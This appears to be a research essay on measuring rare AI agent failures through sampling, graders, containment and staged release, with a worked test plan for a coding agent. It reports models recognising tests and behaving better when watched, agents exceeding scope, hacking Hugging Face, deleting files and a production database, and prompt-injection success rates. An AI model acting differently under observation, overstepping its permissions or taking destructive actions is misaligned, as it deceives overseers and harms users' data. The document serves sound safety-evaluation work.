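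In a motivating experiment, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful answer. The share was 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 18% for Olmo-3-7B, compared with under 2% for each model when they took only the most likely answer. But a grader with one false alarm per 10,000 answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's low figure suggests that the grader is more accurate than that, since a uniform false alarm rate could be no higher than about two in 100,000. The grader may still make more mistakes on other models' answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that grader error affects their estimates but don't correct for it.

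Importance sampling doesn't lower the floor set by the grader's false alarms, because over many repetitions the weighted estimate averages out to the flagged rate, which includes them. But it can hide the floor, since a modified model seldom writes the ordinary answers that cause false alarms, and most tests therefore contain few of them. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimate Phi-4's probability of harm at five in a trillion. For that to be the true flagged rate, the grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than about five in a trillion ordinary answers. It is more likely that the sample missed some answers the grader would flag.

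The simplest way to deal with false alarms is for people to read the flagged answers. One real failure among a thousand false alarms barely changes the count, but a small team can read them all in a few days. Weighted samples usually require less reading, because a few answers with large weights make up most of the estimate and reviewers can start with those.

Missed failures are harder to find. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, the rate of missed failures could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one per 1,000 answers, a thousand times the rate in the example. Testers can instead give the grader answers that people have already confirmed as failures and count how many it misses. A modified model can produce many such answers, though its failures may be more obvious than the original model's.

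### From single answers to agents with tools

None of these studies estimates how often an agent fails when its tools change files, accounts or other systems between steps. Jones and colleagues study the closest subject, asking a model about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but the model only chose between two written options. Yang and colleagues cite destructive agents as their motivation but test for tokens and profanity.

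| Study | Source of rarity | What counted as failure | Rarest result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | One token | One in a billion, checked | Full model |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts | One token | One in a billion, checked | Full model |
| Eshra and colleagues | Mainly prompts | Very long or repetitive answers | One in 4,300, unchecked | Answers only |
| Jones and colleagues | Both | Harmful text or a multiple-choice answer | Worst of 90,000 prompts, checked | Token probabilities or many answers |
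| Angell and colleagues | Answers, then rephrased prompts | Grader's verdict | About one in 10,000, checked | Full model |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | Given tokens or a profanity score | One in a billion, checked | Full model |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers | Grader's score | One in 80,000, checked | Full model for the best version |

The formula for importance sampling extends to agents. When an agent alternates between acting and receiving tool responses, the probability of the whole session is the product of the agent's probabilities and the tool's. If the tool responds in the same way to the original agent and the modified one, its probabilities cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know them. The weight is again a product of ratios P/Q, one for each of the agent's actions. Angell and colleagues give the equivalent formula for conversations with a simulated user and leave the experiments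 to future work. However, the tester has to let a deliberately worse agent act, which is safe only in a sealed environment, and the problem of length returns in a session of 10,000 tokens.

Splitting would avoid those long products, but copying an unfinished session means copying everything the agent has changed. Testers can often save and restore a container's files and running programs, but they can't unsend an email that has already reached a customer, so splitting doesn't work on live services. It also needs a sign that a failure is approaching, and an agent may look normal until it runs the command that deletes a folder.

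Subset simulation over tasks doesn't require access to the model's internals or a way to restart a session halfway. At the earlier price of $1.40 to $1.90 per coding task, 3,700 runs would cost about $5,200 to $7,000, compared with at least $140,000 for the 100,000 plain runs that might give similar precision. To estimate a failure rate that applies to customers, the tester would first have to describe the customers' tasks with numbers that can be varied gradually, and find a score that rises before the agent does any damage.

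## Where AI agents break the assumptions of vehicle testing

Vehicle testers can usually assume that a car drives on a track much as it does on a road, that its developer can describe where it will drive, that a test crash will rarely hurt anyone, and that most failures happen one at a time. Each of these assumptions holds less well for AI agents, so a low failure rate in testing is weaker evidence that an agent is safe to release.

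### Behaving the same when tested

A language model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas nothing in the training of a car's software normally rewards it for telling a test track from a road. The car's software receives the same kind of sensor data in both places. Volkswagen's diesel cars did cut their emissions when their software detected an official test, but engineers had deliberately programmed them to do so.

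In their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 could recognize when it was being tested. They used separate calls to GPT-5.2 to read finished runs and judge whether each was a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

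| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about grading or monitoring | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model states that it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic.

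The detector's near-perfect score shows that the tests are recognisable, but not that the model recognised them while it was working. The detector was given the complete run and only had to classify it as a test or real use. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic mostly came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

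The more often a model recognises tests, the further the measured failure rate can fall below the real one. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real sessions but never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test runs, the measured failure rate is 0.5%, half the real rate. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of the real rate. As with a biased simulator, more runs don't reduce the error.

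Newer models show more awareness of being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, describes a deployment simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original traffic. Some of the gap between the simulation and the original traffic may come from differences between models rather than from the simulation, because several models produced the original traffic. Metagaming was almost equally common in simulation and real use.

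The system card also reports tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In 41.1% of runs at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

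### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the extent to which a model does this its "evaluation invariance". OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for the harmful case, in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

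*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on two of Anthropic's models, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Telling the models in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating only slightly in Claude Fable 5.1, from 57% of runs to 53%, but reduced it from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2.

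The result is very tentative, as peralice acknowledges. It comes from a single task, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws, so its good record on deliberate traps may not extend to situations that look less like traps.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews audit transcripts with interpretability tools, which read a network's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. According to figures that cheema quotes from the system card, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse,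 or by how much.

The GPT-6 Astra system card includes findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the model often considered whether its environment was simulated. If the model breaks rules only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. However, in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted scope. A model that breaks rules only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell simulations from real environments.

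Replaying real work is the best fix available, because it removes most of the artificial clues that the agent is being tested, and developers can check the results after release. But it still misses failures too rare to appear in the sample.

Making models less aware of tests has proved difficult. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes removing training examples that showed such awareness, but it still rose during training. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal representations of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, this made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception. Ordinary tests may therefore have understated the model's willingness to help with misuse, although the suppression could also have changed something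 besides its awareness.

Testers can also exclude runs in which a model shows awareness of being tested. When OpenAI did this for both coding models, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated awareness still could. GPT-6 Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that omits evidence a monitor needs, and OpenAI warns in its research on metagaming that such reasoning may not remain visible.

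### Writing down the operating domain

Traffic varies enormously, but roads and weather follow familiar patterns, and a car can do little except steer, accelerate and brake. Its domain can therefore be described, with much work, by a structured list of conditions and their probabilities, as Wiesbrock does for automatic trains. A general-purpose agent's domain, by contrast, includes whatever its users ask for and every tool they connect.

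Each new tool gives an agent new ways to fail, because the agent can use it together with any tool it already has. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools, and a 21st tool adds 20 more. An agent may pass separate tests of reading email and making payments, but with both tools it could read a fake invoice and pay it.

People also change what they use a model for, and Williams and colleagues list new applications, outside tools, world events and the seasons among the causes. In their data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this, but a measured failure rate could still be out of date within a few months.

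Attackers are a harder problem because an exposure distribution fitted to past use can't predict what they will try once a developer blocks their current method. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment.

In Anthropic's coding tests, adaptive prompt injection attacks succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). If every attempt had that chance of success independently, an attacker who tried 200 times would succeed at least once 56% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 99% against Opus 4.8. Attempts on the same target aren't independent, but the example shows how a fivefold drop in the success rate per attempt can reduce a persistent attacker's overall chance of success by much less.

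A model's resistance to attacks can also fall when the model changes. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests its GPT-6.2 models refuse after finding that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Testers therefore have to repeat attack tests for every version.

Since nobody can list every task, the best fix is to define the domain by permissions: which folders the agent may change, which services it may contact and how much it may spend. Clear instructions help keep the agent within these limits. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra exceeded the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At that lower rate, 100,000 runs would still produce 400 violations, so important restrictions also need technical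 enforcement.

An access control can block a deletion that nobody foresaw, but strict limits make an agent less useful. An agent that tidies code has to delete some files, and it may be allowed to delete one that a colleague still needs. So testers still have to sample recent tasks that the agent's permissions allow, and repeat the tests when people start using the agent differently. They can report the chance that an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts separately from the failure rate in ordinary use, but that estimate covers only the kinds of attack they thought to try.

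### Keeping tests contained

When a vehicle test fails, people can get hurt, but the damage stays near the car. A simulated car exists only in software, a test track has a fence, and a safety driver can brake on public roads. An agent with network access, however, can affect systems far away.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites incidents at several organisations in which AI systems exceeded their instructions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its August 2026 risk report attributes the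 change to greater uncertainty after such incidents.

Making a test more realistic can make it harder to contain. A coding agent's real work may involve the internet, live services and other people's accounts, and a mistake involving any of these can have effects outside the test. Removing them makes the test safer, but it may then miss the conditions that cause a failure, and the model may detect from the gaps that the environment is artificial.

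AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in full containment, using language models to simulate every tool response so that the agent's actions couldn't harm anything real. But the model sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The tests therefore show what the model attempts, but not how often an attempt would succeed against the complete product with its safeguards on.

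A reasonable compromise is to run only the actions that testers can undo and simulate the rest, much as OpenAI's coding simulator does. But the simulation isn't perfect. In the GPT-6 Astra study, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 42.6% of pairs, whereas guessing would give 50%. The rate in the earlier study was 49.5%, though the newer judge may simply have been better at spotting differences.

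Some failures will appear only in live use, where a person who approves risky actions can act as the safety driver. If the agent tries to delete a folder that someone needs, the reviewer refuses, and the tester records a failure without the folder being lost. This works only if the reviewer notices the danger. Someone who has approved 300 harmless requests may approve the harmful one that follows. When damage builds up over several steps that each look harmless, the reviewer may have no obvious point at which to refuse.

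### Treating failures as independent

The usual formulas for sampling error assume that the outcome of each run is independent of the others. That is roughly true of many car crashes, because a skid in one city doesn't make a skid in another more likely. Copies of an agent are more likely to fail together, because thousands of them can encounter the same trigger within minutes, such as a misleading error message in an update to a popular tool.

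Suppose a coding agent carries out 100,000 tasks a day and deletes a needed folder in one of them, on average. If the failures are independent, a day with ten or more deletions would occur about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose that all the deletions come from a trigger that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes the agent fail in 1% of that day's tasks. The average is still one deletion a day, but 1,000 deletions happen on the day the trigger appears.

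For N tasks with failure probability p and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of any two tasks,

variance of total failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is about 1. In the example with the trigger, ρ is only about 0.01, but the variance is about 1,000. The standard deviation rises from one deletion a day to about 32. Total harm may vary even more, because a support team that can restore one folder a day may be unable to restore 1,000.

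A 30-day trial has a 97% chance of missing the trigger. The tester would then have three million tasks without a failure and, using the rule of three, would put the failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate is ten times that limit. Treating each day as one observation gives a safer limit, because after 30 clean days the trigger could still appear on up to one day in ten. If each such day brought 1,000 deletions, the average could be as high as 100 a day.

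Because a language model picks its words partly at random, copies won't always react to a trigger in the same way. If the trigger appeared ten times as often but caused a tenth as many deletions each time, the average would stay the same and the variance would fall to about 100. The July incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated environments), according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, which has the same title. Their behaviour can't count as 1,200 independent observations, because copies can also influence one another.

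Testers can look for shared failures by varying the triggers as well as the tasks. For example, they can change one tool's error message and run many copies of the agent on different projects. This finds only failures caused by triggers the testers thought of, so operators also need to limit the damage from other failures. Operators can release updates in stages, cap the number of deletions across all copies in an hour and keep a way to stop every copy at once. A lower cap prevents more damage but interrupts more legitimate work.

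A second model can check the agent's actions, but it may make the same mistakes. If the agent attempts a harmful deletion once in 1,000 tasks and the checker independently misses one attempt in 100, one task in 100,000 ends in harm. If the misleading error message that leads to each attempt also causes the checker to miss it, the rate is one in 1,000, the same as without a checker.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

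Vehicle fleets have many of these problems too. Waymo's cars share software, and seven of them drove into a closed freeway lane on the same day. Construction zones and stopped school buses exposed faults that earlier testing hadn't prevented. Tests on public roads also endanger people who never agreed to take part. On this view, agents differ from vehicles only in degree, and their developers can borrow remedies such as staged releases and monitoring after release.

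Vehicles and AI agents differ largely in degree on operating domains, containment and correlated failures, but those differences can still determine whether a remedy works. Only cars that reach a closed lane can drive into it, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after its Bay Area incidents. But a faulty tool update could affect thousands of agents before anyone reads the first complaint, so a restriction imposed a day later might come too late.

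The argument is weaker for evaluation awareness. A car may behave differently on a track because the track lacks something real roads have, and engineers can measure the difference and correct for it. A correction for an agent's awareness may fail when the model changes. A correction fitted to Fable 5.1, which hardly reacted to the line about a benchmark, would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

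## A worked test plan for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent that tidies its customers' projects. The test results here are also invented, but the arithmetic applies to any similar plan. The agent fails if it deletes data outside the task, and the company will tolerate one failure in 100,000 tasks. A run with simulated tools costs $0.10, and a run in a container with real files costs $2.

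The container price is realistic. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 each. The simulated price is optimistic, because simulating the tools doesn't make the agent cheaper to run. Ten cents would cover a simulated run only if it skipped most of the work, for example by starting when the agent begins to clean up.

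### Defining the failure

The simplest way to detect a deletion is to compare the files before and after the run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for coding agents, uses this method. In 8–24% of runs on tasks that involved deleting files or moving code between them, two open-source agents running on 2025 models deleted files that nobody had asked them to delete. Those tasks invite such mistakes, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

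The company compares the contents of everything the agent can change, including databases. Comparing only lists of files would miss files that the agent emptied or overwrote, and any changes to data stored outside the project.

The wording of the tasks also matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on harmless requests such as clearing out a folder. Claude Code never went beyond what it was allowed to touch when the request spelled this out, but it did in 17.1% of runs on the same scenarios when the request didn't. In one case, it deleted the only copy of a set of production passwords. Customers rarely spell out such limits, so the company copies the wording of real requests.

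### What the simulated runs find

The company runs 300,000 simulated tasks for $30,000, and a checking program flags 60 of them as containing a deletion outside the task.

A task flagged in simulation may not be a real failure. *Lumen-bench* (2026) reports 1,602 deleted files across its simulated tests but cautions that some of its simulated tools record an attempted action without checking that the target exists. The company therefore reruns the 60 flagged tasks in containers, for $120, and 15 end in a real deletion.

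Some of the other 45 may still be real failures, because the agent's choices are partly random and a task that goes wrong a quarter of the time will usually pass a single rerun. One fresh rerun per task gives an estimate of the failure rate that is right on average, but rerunning each task until it fails would exaggerate the rate.

With 15 confirmed failures in 300,000 tasks, the estimated failure rate is 5 per 100,000, with a 95% lower limit of about 3. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, the chance of confirming 15 or more failures would be less than one in a million. The agent is not ready for release, even if the other 299,940 tasks contain no failures.

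### What the unflagged tasks could hide

The company still needs to know how many failures the simulator missed, because it will use the same simulator to test the repaired agent. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that an analysis will be biased unless it accounts for how a cheap screen selected cases for closer checking.

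The total failure rate has two parts:

failure rate = f·c + (1 − f)·m

Here f is the share of tasks that the checker flags, c is the share of flagged tasks that fail in a container, and m is the share of unflagged tasks that would fail there. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a similar sum to estimate how many police crash reports involve a pregnancy, adding the cases its first search missed to those it found.

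In this example f is 0.0002 and c is 0.25, so the first part is 5 per 100,000. To estimate m, the company runs 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged tasks in containers for $6,000, and none fails. By the rule of three, m could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 300 missed failures. The second part could therefore be 100 per 100,000, which is 20 times the confirmed rate and 100 times the limit.

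The bound dominates because nearly all tasks are unflagged, so almost all of the uncertainty about m carries into the total. A large error in m is also realistic. The calculator-hacking forecast by Williams and colleagues was 21 times too low, and an error of that size would turn 5 failures per 100,000 into 105.

The company has now spent $36,120. If it had spent all of that on container runs, it could have done 18,060 of them. With a failure rate of 5 per 100,000, there would have been a 40% chance of finding no failures, and engineers would have had at most a few examples to learn from. But finding no failures would have bounded the total failure rate at 17 per 100,000, which is much tighter than the bound from the simulator and the 3,000 checks together. Simulation is therefore a better use of money for finding failures, but container runs are better for showing that failures are rare.

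### Three ways to lower the bound

The bound falls in proportion to the number of container runs. Checking 30,000 unflagged tasks without finding a failure would lower it to 10 per 100,000 and cost $60,000. Lowering it to 1 per 100,000 would take 300,000 checks and cost $600,000, and the company could then drop the simulator and test only in containers. Spending another $60,000 on simulated runs would not change the bound.

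A better simulator misses fewer failures, but 3,000 clean checks give the same bound no matter how good the simulator is, so the company also has to measure the improvement. It can do this by running the simulator on tasks known to have caused deletions elsewhere. If the simulator reproduces all 60 such failures in a set of 60, it probably misses no more than 5% of failures of that kind. The 15 confirmed failures would then imply about 16 in total, or 5.3 per 100,000.

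This result is much stronger than the one from the random checks, but it holds only if the known failures resemble those the agent will cause in future. The known failures must also come from incidents or container tests, because failures found by the simulator can't show what it misses. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a useful test case. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, and a simulator that treats every folder as ordinary would miss this failure.

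The third way is to assume that missed failures can occur only in certain tasks. Suppose the agent uses a delete, move or overwrite command in only 10% of the unflagged tasks. If missed failures can occur only in those tasks, 3,000 checks among them that find no failures put an upper limit on the total rate from missed failures of 10 per 100,000 instead of 100. The company has to defend that assumption, and it might be wrong. For example, the agent could run a project's build script that deletes a folder, even though the agent itself never used a delete command.

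A compromise is to check suspicious tasks more often without ignoring the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with posts. It uses a form of importance sampling that favours posts with a high risk score but gives every post some chance of selection.

For the coding agent, the company might use 2,500 checks on the suspicious tenth of tasks and 500 on the rest. If most missed failures are in the suspicious tenth, this split makes the company more likely to find one. But if it finds none and stops assuming that most are in that tenth, the bound rises to 540 per 100,000, because only 500 checks cover the other 90% of tasks.

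### Testing the fix

Engineers find that most of the 15 deletions happened because the agent treats files that version control doesn't track as leftovers. They change the agent to ask the user before deleting such a file. There is some evidence for this kind of fix. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the one agent product that asks before continuing overstepped its task in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the other three.

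The company reruns each of the 60 flagged tasks five times in containers, for $600, and sees no deletions. The failure rate on those tasks has probably fallen from 25% to below 1%. If so, their contribution to the overall rate falls from 5 per 100,000 to at most 0.2. The reruns don't cover failures the simulator missed or new ones the fix introduced.

Treating the repaired agent as a new product and restarting the count from zero is risky, because a system given the same test again and again will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. Littlewood and Wright (1997) make this point in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, written after a discussion about the protection system of a nuclear reactor. They propose keeping every failure on record and assuming that the fix changed nothing.

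On that principle, if the agent fails 15 of the first 300,000 tasks, the company needs to run about 2.3 million tasks in total, with no failures in the remaining two million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the requirement can be several times larger if the tester assumes less about how reliable the software was before testing.

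The company starts from zero anyway, arguing that the 300 clean reruns show the fix changed something. That argument is reasonable for the known cause, but an outside reviewer should treat it as an assumption.

### Releasing in steps

The company now releases the agent to a growing number of customers. If the fix did not work, the failure rate is still at least 5 per 100,000, which gives the following figures.

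| Total tasks without a failure | Tasks added in this step | 95% upper bound per 100,000 | Expected deletions in this step if the fix did not work | Chance that an unfixed agent gets this far without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 30 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 10 | Less than one in a million |

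The first two steps are poor tests of the fix, since an unfixed agent would probably pass both. They mainly protect against a much worse agent. If the simulator missed as many failures as the bound allows, the deletion rate could be about 105 per 100,000. The company would then expect one deletion in the first step and about nine in the second.

Tenfold steps also require a lot of confidence in advance. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far a record without failures can support the next stage of a release. To be 95% confident of no failure over ten times as much further use, a developer has to start out 93% sure that the system has no dangerous fault. A developer who starts out 50% sure can extend use by only a fifth with the same 95% confidence, which here means 200 more tasks after the first 1,000.

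Container runs can't simply replace the early steps either. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a vehicle example in which 1,000 clean scenarios from an old setting raised confidence that the system was safe in a new one only from 84% to 90%.

### Stopping rules

The company sets these rules before the first customer uses the agent:

1. Any confirmed deletion outside the task stops all new tasks until engineers have found the cause.
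2. A task counts as clean only after an automatic comparison of the customer's data before and after it.
3. No single task may delete more than 50 files without a person's approval.
4. If a deletion occurs before 300,000 clean tasks, it stays on the record and the required total rises.

The first rule limits the damage only if someone notices the deletion quickly. At 10,000 tasks a day, the agent would run another 70,000 tasks during a week's delay. If unfixed, it would cause 3.5 more deletions at a rate of 5 per 100,000 tasks, or more than 70 at 105 per 100,000. The second rule is meant to shorten the delay from days to minutes.

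Even minutes can be too long within one task. The agent in the junction incident allegedly deleted the 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The third rule limits such losses, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting one important file.

For the fourth rule, the company uses the totals that Littlewood and Wright calculated for a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, multiplied by 100 to match this agent's limit. The resulting totals are about 664,000 tasks with one failure, 840,000 with two and just over a million with three. If a deletion occurs at task 150,000, the company needs 514,000 more clean tasks, instead of the 300,000 it would need if it restarted from zero.

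The extra confidence compensates for the extra chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at 300,000 tasks and about a 6% chance of passing at any of the four totals. If the totals required only 95% confidence (300,000, 474,000, 630,000 and 775,000 tasks), its chance of passing at any of them would be about 11%. Starting from zero after every failure would be much worse, because the same agent would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

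### A checklist for reviewing another team's plan

- Would the test detect every way of losing data, including overwriting? Qu and colleagues note that a test can't count an action that its logs don't record.
- Do the requests resemble those of real customers, or do they tell the agent what to leave alone?
- Does the agent still do its job? An agent that refuses every task deletes nothing. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) therefore checks separately whether the agent finished the task, and pairs each risky task with a harmless one.
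- How many unflagged runs did the team check in a more realistic environment, and did it choose them at random? If the answer is none, the simulated failure rate has no upper bound.
- How many of the runs are really independent? If 3,000 checks come from 300 projects and failures depend on the project, the bound could be as weak as 1 in 100. *AgentS4D* (2026) allows for this by resampling whole groups of related tasks when it calculates margins of error. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make results "extremely optimistic".
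- Which assumption lowers the bound most, and what evidence for it comes from outside the simulator?
- Which version of the agent produced each result, and what happened to the failures of earlier versions?
- Did the team set the failure limit and stopping rules before seeing any results? Bhardwaj recommends allowing a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides pass and fail. A clean simulation with only 3,000 container checks would deserve it here.
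- How many more tasks will the agent complete before someone notices a deletion?
- Has anyone restored a customer's data from the backups? Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS along with a backup on the same storage volume.
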